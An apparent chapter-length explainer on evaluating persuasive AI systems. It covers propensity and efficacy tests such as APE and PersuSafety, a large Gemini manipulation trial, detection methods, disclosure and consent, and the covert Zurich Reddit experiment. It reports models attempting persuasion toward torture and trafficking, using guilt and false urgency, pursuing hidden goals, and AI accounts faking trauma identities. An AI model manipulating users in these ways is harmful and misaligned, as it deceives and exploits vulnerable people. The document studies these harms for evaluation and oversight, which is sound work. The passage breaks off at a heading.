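Researchers test persuasive dialogue systems for two properties, propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a system attempts harmful persuasion or uses manipulative cues. These cues are observable features of a message, such as a guilt appeal or false urgency, that researchers count as signs of manipulation. Efficacy is how much the system changes what people believe or do. If a charity's chatbot sent a user five guilt appeals and the user ignored them all, it would have high propensity but low efficacy. The reverse would be true of a bot that got the user to give away their rent money with one friendly sentence.

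A system's propensity to attempt persuasion is easy to measure because language models can play the users. Measuring efficacy, or whether the attempts work, requires real participants, whom researchers can't ethically try to harm. Researchers therefore test efficacy only with small stakes, which leaves the efficacy of the most dangerous kinds of persuasion untested.

### Whether a model will try

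A failed attempt at persuasion can still be a bad sign, because the same message may work on a more vulnerable reader. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) therefore introduce the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which counts attempts whether or not they succeed. They instruct a model to persuade a user of some statement. Another model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing. After each of the persuader's three messages, a language model acting as judge decides whether the message was an attempt to persuade.

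The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers seriously wrong, such as torture and human trafficking. All the models in the main comparison tried to persuade users of the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried to persuade them of 59 of the 100 statements in the last category. When the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts, it refused every time. Its safety training had evidently covered requests for help with such acts much better than requests to persuade someone else to commit them.

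The judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time, on a sample that deliberately included hard cases. Changing the judge and the simulated user moved GPT-4o's rate on the clearly harmful statements between 56% and 74%, so the exact figure is uncertain, though the main finding holds. However, the judge did no better than chance at grading the intensity of a model's attempts on a 100-point scale, so APE counts a mild suggestion and a determined campaign equally.

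FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the test, told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the results, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer versions of their models made far fewer harmful attempts. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro did so on almost all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reversed Google's earlier improvement. All three companies have released newer models since, but the reversal shows that a good result for one version doesn't reliably predict the result for the next.

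A model's settings can affect its behaviour as much as its version does. Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 90% of the clearly harmful statements when set to reason briefly, and about 25% when set to reason at length. This setting made no difference for the GPT and Claude models. A developer who tested Gemini at only one setting could badly misjudge its behaviour at the other.

APE measures whether models obey a blunt instruction to persuade, which differs from what most deployers do. A charity would not tell its bot to promote human trafficking, for example, but it could use the researchers' published code for generating new topics to add its own statements, such as "You should donate before you pay your electricity bill". Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, has a ready-made version of *APE* that also includes a baseline condition without the instruction to persuade.

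Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, examined how models persuade once they have agreed to do so. Their test, PersuSafety, has 472 tasks with unethical goals, such as a financial scam, and 100 with ethically neutral goals. A model talks with a simulated user for up to 15 turns, and a judge scores the conversation for each of 15 unethical tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

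In one study of eight models, all now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused unethical tasks most often but used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted. The researchers scored each model only on the tasks it had accepted, so the scores come from different sets of tasks and this contrast is less firm than it looks. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a model which often refuses will behave well in the tasks it accepts.

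The neutral tasks are more relevant to an ordinary deployer, whose goal is usually legitimate. When the researchers told Claude about the simulated user's weak points, its scores in these tasks rose from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping and from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals. Pressure such as a deadline or a penalty for failure raised GPT-4o's average across all the tactics from 0.24 to 0.29. A charity that wrote "this donor hates to disappoint people" and "we must reach our target by Friday" into its bot's instructions might get more guilt appeals without asking for any.

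### What a model says without a goal

Poungpeth and colleagues audited 6,000 simulated conversations, and in half of them the model was told to be as persuasive as possible. Even models with no persuasive goal used a persuasive technique in nearly every reply, so the presence of techniques can't distinguish a neutral assistant from one with such a goal, but the mix of techniques is more informative.

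When the models were told to persuade, the share of replies that used framing (presenting facts in a favourable light) rose by 18.4 percentage points, and the share that encouraged the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%. If the charity's bot never invited Ruth to think it over, that might be a better warning sign than an occasional emotional appeal.

The mix of techniques also varied by topic. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement is usually kind, but the researchers point out that it can also validate a harmful belief. A count of techniques doesn't record what the model is encouraging, so Tessa's praise for a user who had felt confident when underweight would count the same as praise for someone who had asked a doctor for help.

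### Measuring the effect on people

The fullest study of manipulation with real participants comes from Google DeepMind, where Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each person took part in one of three domains:

- Public policy: participants rated their support for a policy. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group.
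- Finance: they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. Then they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra £1 on the portfolio they had chosen.
- Health: they chose between two supplements, one stronger but riskier than the other. Then they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

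The researchers randomly assigned people to read one-sided information cards, talk with a model that had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive anyone, or talk with one that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Each conversation ran for at least five exchanges.

The researchers measured belief change in two ways. They counted a belief as "flipped" if a person started out disagreeing and crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as "strengthened" if a person started out neutral or in agreement and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. The percentages in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

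| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
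| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

#### Reading an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report these comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Suppose 20% of people donate after reading cards and 30% donate after talking with a chatbot:

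$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.30/0.70}{0.20/0.80} = \frac{0.429}{0.25} \approx 1.71$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that the outcome was less common with the chatbot. A ratio of 1.71 is easy to misread as "71% more likely", but the increase here is 50%. The exaggeration is larger for more common outcomes. In the finance domain, the odds ratio for a flipped belief was 3.44 with a covert goal and tactics, but the share of people who changed sides less than doubled.

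Each ratio also has a margin of error. The ratio for donations in the policy domain was 1.25 with tactics, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.58. The data are therefore about as consistent with no effect as with an increase of more than half in the odds of donating.

#### What the study found

In the policy and finance domains, the AI changed beliefs more than the cards did. It also led more people to sign petitions and stake their bonus. Its effects on other actions, including both actions in the health domain, were small enough to be due to chance.

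Health was also the only domain where the AI sometimes did worse than the cards. With a covert goal but no tactics, it strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very helpful, perhaps because the model's safety training made it stiff on medical subjects. The health cards were also unusually effective, possibly because they were written as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. The low figure therefore shows that the chatbot was less persuasive than a set of one-sided reviews, but not that it was harmless.

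To measure propensity, meaning how often the tested model used manipulative cues, the team had a language model search the policy conversations for eight of them. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, unfair attacks on an out-group, attempts to make users doubt the people and institutions around them, and attempts to make users doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal.

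More than tripling the rate of cues made little difference in the policy domain, where 49% of opponents changed sides when the model was told to use the tactics and 46% did when it wasn't. This is the main evidence that a higher propensity to manipulate does not always mean higher efficacy. But instructions to manipulate did make the model better at flipping beliefs about health and at strengthening beliefs about finance. The team counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether extra cues explain the health and finance results.

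Participants changed their beliefs less in policy conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt than in other policy conversations, and more in those that attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. No cue was significantly associated with signing or donating. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

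The cue counts are uncertain too. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with ordinary people only 57% of the time on borderline ones. When experts reviewed a small sample of borderline messages, they agreed slightly more with the model than with ordinary people, but not much with either. Some of this disagreement probably reflects the dispute about what manipulation is. For example, an appeal to fear counts as a cue only if it exaggerates the danger, and people differ about how dangerous things are.

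Akbulut and colleagues also ran the policy conversations with simulated participants. The share of replies with cues roughly doubled, to 64.5% with tactics and 22.3% without. APE and PersuSafety use only simulated users, so their rates may also differ noticeably from what real users would encounter.

Results from India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, people in India were more likely to sign a policy petition or donate, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs about a policy. The researchers conclude that findings from one country may not apply in another. This is sensible, but the comparisons pooled all the conditions, so they show that people in different countries responded differently to the tasks, not that the AI's effect differed.

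#### What the outcomes leave out

None of the outcomes in this study is clearly a harm. Someone who moves imaginary money into the steadier fund and then stakes £1 on that choice may have acted prudently. The study measures influence under safe conditions and does not show whether the same influence would lead someone into a ruinous investment. A single paid session also guarantees exposure, which ordinary use may not, as the eight-week stealth experiment showed.

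A null result can also mislead if the study was too small to detect a difference that matters. In a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it had seen no evidence that the model's greater propensity to manipulate made it more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of belief change had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide to establish a difference. They think the newer model was probably more persuasive.

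### Predicting belief change from a transcript

If software could estimate from a transcript how much a conversation had changed someone's beliefs, a deployer could check every conversation without surveying anyone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 1,035 people in the US and UK who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conditions the assistant had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making the user rely on AI for emotional support, or beneficial, such as encouraging independence. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

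The team took prompts from four earlier methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion and applied them to the transcripts. They then calculated the correlation between the scores and the size of each person's belief shift, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Nearly all the correlations fell between −0.05 and 0.04, which could be chance. The exception was a simple rating of the conversation's overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, which had a correlation of only 0.137.

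Asking a language model to predict the person's final rating worked better. Across four models, the correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Information about the person's background and personality made no consistent difference.

But part of this success may have little to do with the conversation. The predicting models also received the person's starting rating, which is informative by itself because someone who starts at 95 has far more room to move down than up. A fair test would compare their predictions with predictions from the starting rating alone. The best model was also wrong by an average of 14 points per person, so it couldn't reliably identify which people a conversation had changed.

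Manipulation detectors may still be good at finding process harm, such as a bot inventing a supporter who will double Ruth's gift. But when a detector finds no manipulation, the deployer can't take that as evidence that the bot has little influence.

### Comparing AI with public deliberation

The methods described so far measure how much people change, but people often change their minds for good reasons. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore compares the influence of AI with that of deliberative polls, the standard that the Cosmos Institute favours. In these polls, a random sample of citizens state their views on policies before and after reading balanced briefing materials, discussing the policies in small groups and questioning experts who disagree. The change in their views is an estimate of how public opinion would change if people had the time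 and information to think.

In one study, researchers took 65 proposals from four earlier American polls and had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models. Three-quarters of participants discussed a set of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and had no persuasive goal. Even so, about 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views.

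Opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. This relationship held for proposals about American politics and AI, but did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some of them much more than others.

The AI conversations left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican practically unchanged, whereas in the original polls it shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a room full of political opponents is less likely to do, but they didn't test this explanation.

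The main advantage of this yardstick is that people can accept it without agreeing on policy. Supporters and opponents of a carbon tax may both think that balanced materials and open discussion are a fair way to change minds. But organisers still have to choose the experts and materials, and nobody can do that with complete neutrality.

A more serious problem is that the benchmark compares the views people ended up with, not how they reached them. A chatbot could move people in the same direction as a poll by inventing statistics, or in the opposite direction by telling them something true that the poll's organisers had left out. The researchers acknowledge both problems and warn developers against training models to match the polls. Some of the polls are also getting old. In addition, 34 of the 65 proposals concern how AI chatbots should behave, and a chatbot isn't an ideal partner for discussing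 that subject.

It is therefore fairer to use the conclusions of informed citizens to flag possible problems than to decide whether a model passes. If a model consistently moved people away from those conclusions, someone should investigate why, especially if it moved them towards whatever suited its developer. The comparison fits general assistants better than openly persuasive systems, since a campaign's chatbot is supposed to favour one side.

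### Why trials miss rare harm

Suppose the charity tries its bot on 200 donors and none of them comes to serious harm. This sounds like good evidence of safety, but it rules out only fairly common harms. If the bot harms a share $p$ of users, the chance of seeing no harm among $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this chance to 5%:

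$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three. For 200 users it gives 3/200, or 1.5%. If the bot harmed one donor in 67, the trial would still have about a 5% chance of finding no harm. If the charity then used the bot with 100,000 donors, it could harm as many as 1,500 of them. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users with no harm among them, and a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

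Even these numbers are best-case figures, which hold only if the researchers notice every case and the harm never happens without the bot. Donors miss bills for many reasons, so without a control group, a few missed bills in the trial would not show that the bot caused them. If 1% of donors would miss a bill anyway and the bot doubled this to 2%, the charity would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

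The people in a trial may also be at lower risk of harm than the people who later use the system. Tessa's trial excluded women who already had an eating disorder, who are the most likely to be harmed by diet advice. The rule of three does not apply to groups that the researchers excluded.

#### What health-chatbot studies report

Most studies of health chatbots are far too small to detect rare harm. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes* (Aggarwal, Tam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of chatbots for purposes such as exercise and quitting smoking. The median study had 116 participants, so even if none of them were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 2.6%. Only four studies were randomised, and nine compared people before and after, with no control group.

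Seven of the 15 studies also lost many participants before the end. People may leave a study because a chatbot upsets them or makes things worse, so researchers who analyse only those who stay could miss these harms.

*New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025), a later review of chatbots that use motivational interviewing, covers 15 studies, three of them randomised. It reports that only two discussed measures to keep generated content safe, such as expert review, and its summary table lists ten as not addressing safety concerns. Nine of the systems followed rules instead of generating text freely, so their designers had less reason to worry about what the chatbot might invent, but Tessa's developers found that scripted replies can still hurt someone.

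Safety measures also differ from adverse-event reports. An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. Drug trials routinely record these events in every group so that researchers can compare the groups. Karve and colleagues sorted the outcomes of their 15 studies into behaviour, psychology and engagement, and Aggarwal and colleagues collected data on health behaviours and on whether people could and would use the chatbot. Neither review had a category for harm to participants, so the reviews don't show how many studies recorded adverse events. The small number of studies that dealt with safety at all suggests that few did.

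For a chatbot that helps people quit smoking, adverse events might include a relapse, a panic attack or a decision to stop taking prescribed medicine. Researchers would learn much more by asking every participant about such events, including the control group and people who dropped out. Otherwise, a study may report no adverse events only because nobody asked about them.

### Combining the methods

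Each method would miss a different problem with the charity's bot.

| Method | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Tests of whether the model will attempt harmful persuasion | A bot that refuses extreme requests but presses poor donors for £5 |
| Counts of persuasive techniques or manipulative cues | A friendly, accurate message that leads someone to give too much |
| Randomised trials | Harm that is rare, appears later or affects people outside the trial |
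| Predictions from transcripts | Most of the individuals whom the bot has changed |
| Comparison with deliberative polls | Anything that isn't a question of public policy |

A sensible combination starts with the cheapest tests, in which the charity or its provider could run the complete system, with its real instructions, against simulated donors before any real donor hears from the bot. Some of the simulated donors should come in matched pairs, like the customers in Jiang and colleagues' tests, to show whether the bot presses harder on people in difficulty. A full run of APE takes about ten minutes on a commercial model, so the charity should repeat such tests whenever the provider changes the model. A person should also read a sample of the conversations, since automated judges are weakest on borderline messages.

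The charity could then try the bot on a few hundred past donors, with a randomly chosen control group that doesn't receive the appeal. Besides counting gifts, it should ask both groups a month later whether they regret a gift, have cancelled one or have missed a bill. It should look at the largest gifts as well as the average.

If this goes well, the charity could expand to 3,000 donors and then to 30,000, keeping a control group throughout. Complaints and cancellations can help find individual cases of harm, but they can't replace the survey, because a donor who is ashamed of having given too much may never complain. The charity should also decide before it starts how much harm would make it stop, because once the donations are coming in, it will have a strong reason to explain away the first few cases.

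## Disclosure and consent

Before a charity tries its chatbot on past donors, it has to decide what to tell them. It could disclose six things:

- identity: the donor is talking with a machine
- aim: the machine is trying to get a donation
- sponsor: who pays for it, and who gains if it succeeds
- techniques: how it persuades, for instance by asking for a small gift first and a larger one later
- knowledge: what it has on record about the donor, or guesses from their messages
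- exit: how to stop the conversation or reach a person

A notice that reads "You are chatting with our AI assistant" discloses only the system's identity. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn want deployers of commercial systems to also disclose the sponsor and the aim, get meaningful consent to personalised persuasion and give people an easy way to decline. They did not test whether these safeguards work.

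### What valid consent requires

Consent is valid if the person understands what they are agreeing to, agrees freely and is capable of making the decision. People don't have to understand everything about a chatbot before agreeing to talk with it, so a deployer needs a rule for choosing what to disclose. A sensible one is to disclose any fact that might lead a reasonable person to refuse the conversation or listen more critically. The table applies this rule to a coaching chatbot that a smoker downloaded to help them quit, and to a sales assistant that pops up when Ruth visits an online bookshop.

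| | Coach the smoker chose | Shop assistant Ruth didn't ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Necessary, though usually obvious | Necessary, though usually obvious |
| Aim | The smoker set it, so the coach must ask before changing it | Ruth expects selling, but not a push towards particular books |
| Sponsor | Necessary if, say, a maker of nicotine gum pays for the app | Necessary if publishers pay for recommendations |
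| Techniques | A general description at sign-up | Any that she wouldn't expect from a shop |
| Knowledge | Which health details it keeps, and who else sees them | Any use of her past purchases, or of guesses about her mood or budget |
| Exit | A way to pause or delete it, and to reach a person in a crisis | A way to close it and carry on shopping |

A smoker who signs up for an app to help them quit has agreed to hear arguments for quitting, but not for losing weight or buying a particular brand of gum. Even that agreement may not be valid if the smoker's employer required the app, because the smoker might not have felt free to refuse.

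People expect shops to sell to them, so an online bookshop's assistant can openly recommend a book without first asking a customer's permission, even though she hasn't explicitly agreed to anything by opening the web page. This implied consent covers only what she would expect. If a publisher has paid for the recommendation, or the assistant chose the book because her messages sounded lonely, the shop has to tell her.

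Techniques are the hardest thing to disclose well. A quit-smoking coach that announced each reflection before making it would be very irritating. It is probably enough to explain at the start that the coach will mostly ask about the smoker's own reasons for quitting. Deployers should probably not use a technique that would stop working if the user read a plain description of it.

General notices also have limits, especially about the information a system has. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines systems that adapt their arguments to a person's bodily signals, and points out that people may learn that such sensing takes place without learning when or how it changed a particular reply. A user could agree to "personalised recommendations" without knowing which sentence the assistant had tailored to her.

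### Why an AI label may not protect people

The easiest of these facts to disclose is that the system is a chatbot, and EU law has required providers to make this clear to users since August 2026. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of this disclosure in fundraising. In the study, 790 people talked with a chatbot that asked them to donate part of their $2 payment to Save the Children. Its messages appeared under the name "Jessie" for some participants and "Jessie (bot)" for others.

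The label made little difference to what people believed. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" at least ten times, 36.1% still thought they had talked with a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". But people who believed that Jessie was human were more likely to donate, and those who saw the plain name and suspected a bot were the least likely. Personal questions such as "Do you have kids?" also worked better on people who took Jessie for a human.

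These results don't show that the belief caused the giving, because the researchers could randomise the label but not what people believed. Trusting people may have been more likely both to donate and to believe that Jessie was a person. When Shi and colleagues looked only at participants who believed the label they saw, the bot label was associated with fewer donations. However, excluding the sceptics meant that the comparison was no longer randomised.

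The technology has also changed. The chatbot Jessie mostly reused sentences from the human conversations that Wang and colleagues had collected. People now recognise chatbots easily, and a label can't change much if they already know they are talking to an AI. In the disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, nearly everyone knew they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of the people who had seen no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

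Knowing that the partner is a machine might even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion. Participants who were told their partner was an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

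People's beliefs about machines seem to explain this. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many described its position as fixed or hard-coded. People who think they can't change the other side's mind have little reason to object. But objecting is also how people defend their own view, so those who don't object are more open to the other side's arguments.

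This effect may not extend to every subject. People care more about immigration than about when to exercise, and may defend their views on it whoever is listening. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports on a study in which AI dialogues weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised the partner as AI. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* states in its full title that chatbots do so "despite" being perceived as AI, the opposite of Tomaino's result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label had practically no effect. Because these results are mixed, deployers can't rely on an identity label to protect people.

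People should know that they are talking with a machine, because it affects what they can reasonably believe. In one conversation, Jessie, a chatbot asking for money, wrote about what it would do "if I was raising my kids in Syria". A human who wrote this would be expressing sympathy, but a chatbot has no children, so the remark gives a false picture of who is asking.

### Warnings about the aim

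Disclosing the aim works better, at least in politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr roughly halved their chatbot's effect by showing people its actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal. People who saw the instructions argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but were no angrier. This fits the theory that people reinterpret a message once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them.

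They also thought less of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. Campaigns therefore have a reason to disclose as little as they can, and some could lie about their aims. The researchers argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, and note that the effect might wear off as people get used to the notices.

A much vaguer warning may work almost as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warnings cut attitude change by about 48%, but this was an average of only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the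 chatbots hadn't moved people very far on some issues.

In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference. The warnings didn't measurably reduce trust in AI in general either.

However, a warning can also protect a false belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy. Those who saw a short message describing the AI as biased against their party pushed back more, and the conversation changed their beliefs 28% less. A politician could use such a message to keep supporters from accepting a correction. A warning about a particular system's real aim is harder to misuse than a general message that AI is biased, because people can check whether it is true.

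Disclosure made little difference to what shoppers chose in an experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The researchers warned one group that the chatbot would promote some e-books, and marked those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who got no warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were probably about as good as the others and people had little reason to avoid them. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, a larger drop than with disclosure.

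#### Warnings during the conversation

Users may have forgotten a notice shown at the start by the time the pressure begins. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested an animated dog that sits beside the chat and warns the user when a separate AI model detects a manipulative message. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot they had scripted to use tactics such as flattering people, favouring certain brands and claiming human feelings.

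Without the dog, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations that the chatbot was steering them towards. This fell to 53.7% when the dog warned them as soon as it detected a tactic. Making them write a response to each warning didn't help, and if anything they followed more of the recommendations (63.0%) than with warnings alone. Briefing people about the tactics in advance didn't significantly reduce the rate either. But with only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

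Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged flattery 4.0% of the time, and it had the highest compliance rate, at 77.0%. They flagged claims to human feelings or experience more often (14.0%), but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that used them. People can therefore resist a tactic they can't identify, or comply with one they have spotted, so asking users whether they noticed anything is a poor test of whether a warning has worked.

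### The r/changemyview experiment

The researchers who ran the Zurich experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview forum did not disclose it until they had finished. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-run accounts to argue with people who had invited challenges to their opinions. The accounts made more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum banned undisclosed AI content, and the researchers had not asked its moderators or users for permission.

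AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the announcement in which the moderators told users what had happened. Some accounts had invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. One account described being abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. The researchers also used a second language model to guess each user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts in order to tailor the replies.

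#### The ethical review

An ethics committee had reviewed the project. In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich submitted a plan for four studies on reducing political polarisation, one of which involved chatbots in online forums. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee called this one "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, and the researchers went ahead without following the forum's rules.

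The committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on people's values. According to the moderators, the researchers then switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

The university's account of who was responsible is hard to follow. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, so responsibility lay with the researchers (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). But the moderators say the ethics committee told them it had formally warned the principal investigator.

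#### The complaint and the defence

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025 to disclose the study. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and, in late April, told the forum's users about the study. They asked the university to apologise, advise against publication, review how it had approved the project and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The committee promised stricter scrutiny but said it had no power to stop publication. The university added that the risks were "minimal" and the insights too important to suppress.

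The researchers defended the study by arguing that people on the forum had asked for arguments against their views, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they also hoped to help communities protect themselves from more malicious uses of AI.

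The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. This is only a partial answer, because researchers can't use a copy to test whether an argument would change the mind of someone who is free to ignore it. The Zurich researchers had a real question that was hard to study any other way, but that doesn't explain why they needed an account posing as a rape victim. Checking the comments for harm didn't protect users from this, because the people checking saw nothing wrong with such an identity.

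Bioethicists accept some research without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out the usual conditions. The risks must be no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the intrusion. Researchers must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' authorisation as well, as researchers need a school's permission to study its pupils. She thinks the false trauma therapist probably ruled out "low risk", because people don't discuss traumatic events in everyday life.

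Others saw damage to the forum itself. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking with bots, and whether the forum can still serve its purpose if they don't.

Reddit removed the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university opened an investigation and said its ethics committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments of this kind.

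The forum's users had agreed to hear from other humans with real experiences, under rules that excluded bots. The researchers' best argument was that these users wanted someone to challenge their views, but wanting that was not consent to a machine that profiled them and made up a past to suit them.

### Whether consent makes persuasion acceptable

Many people would say that persuasion is acceptable if the user agreed to it. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

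1. People are entitled to decide who may try to change their minds, and about what.
2. If someone who is able to decide freely agrees to such an attempt, and knows the facts that matter, the attempt doesn't wrong them.
3. The user agreed to this system's persuasion in that way.
4. Therefore, the system's persuasion doesn't wrong the user.

People have some entitlement to consent before a system tries to change their attitudes or behaviour, but it is limited. Friends, preachers and newspaper columnists argue with people uninvited, and an open argument that someone can walk away from hardly needs permission. Consent matters more when a system uses personal data, makes repeated attempts or applies pressure.

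The argument that consent makes this kind of influence acceptable often fails in practice because users never agreed to it. Clicking "accept" on terms they haven't read isn't informed consent, and neither is posting on a forum. Even when users do consent, the argument doesn't cover harm to third parties or harm to the users themselves from the resulting change in attitude or behaviour.

#### Changing preferences

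A persuasive system can change the preferences people use to judge it. Suppose a smoker signs up with a coaching chatbot to cut down to five cigarettes a day. Over three months, the chatbot persuades them to quit altogether, run every morning and avoid friends who smoke. The user says they are delighted, but the chatbot helped to produce the values behind that approval, so the approval can't show that they agreed to the change. If later approval were enough, any manipulation would be acceptable as long as it changed users' values enough to make them approve of it.

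A coach should ask for consent again whenever the goal changes, and later approval should count as evidence but not as consent. Forbidding a coach from changing anyone's values would be too strict, since education and friendship also change people in ways they couldn't have agreed to beforehand, and few people object.

Approval is better evidence when the person knows how the system influenced them. Salvi and colleagues let shoppers exchange their chosen book for $1, then revealed which books the chatbot had promoted and offered the choice again. At first, 30–39% kept the book, but after the reveal this fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, equivalent to roughly one in seven keepers changing their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had already seen "Sponsored" labels, which suggests that the labels hadn't given them all the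 information they wanted. Most people stood by their choice, but choosing a free e-book is a weak test of people's values.

#### Crisis and addiction

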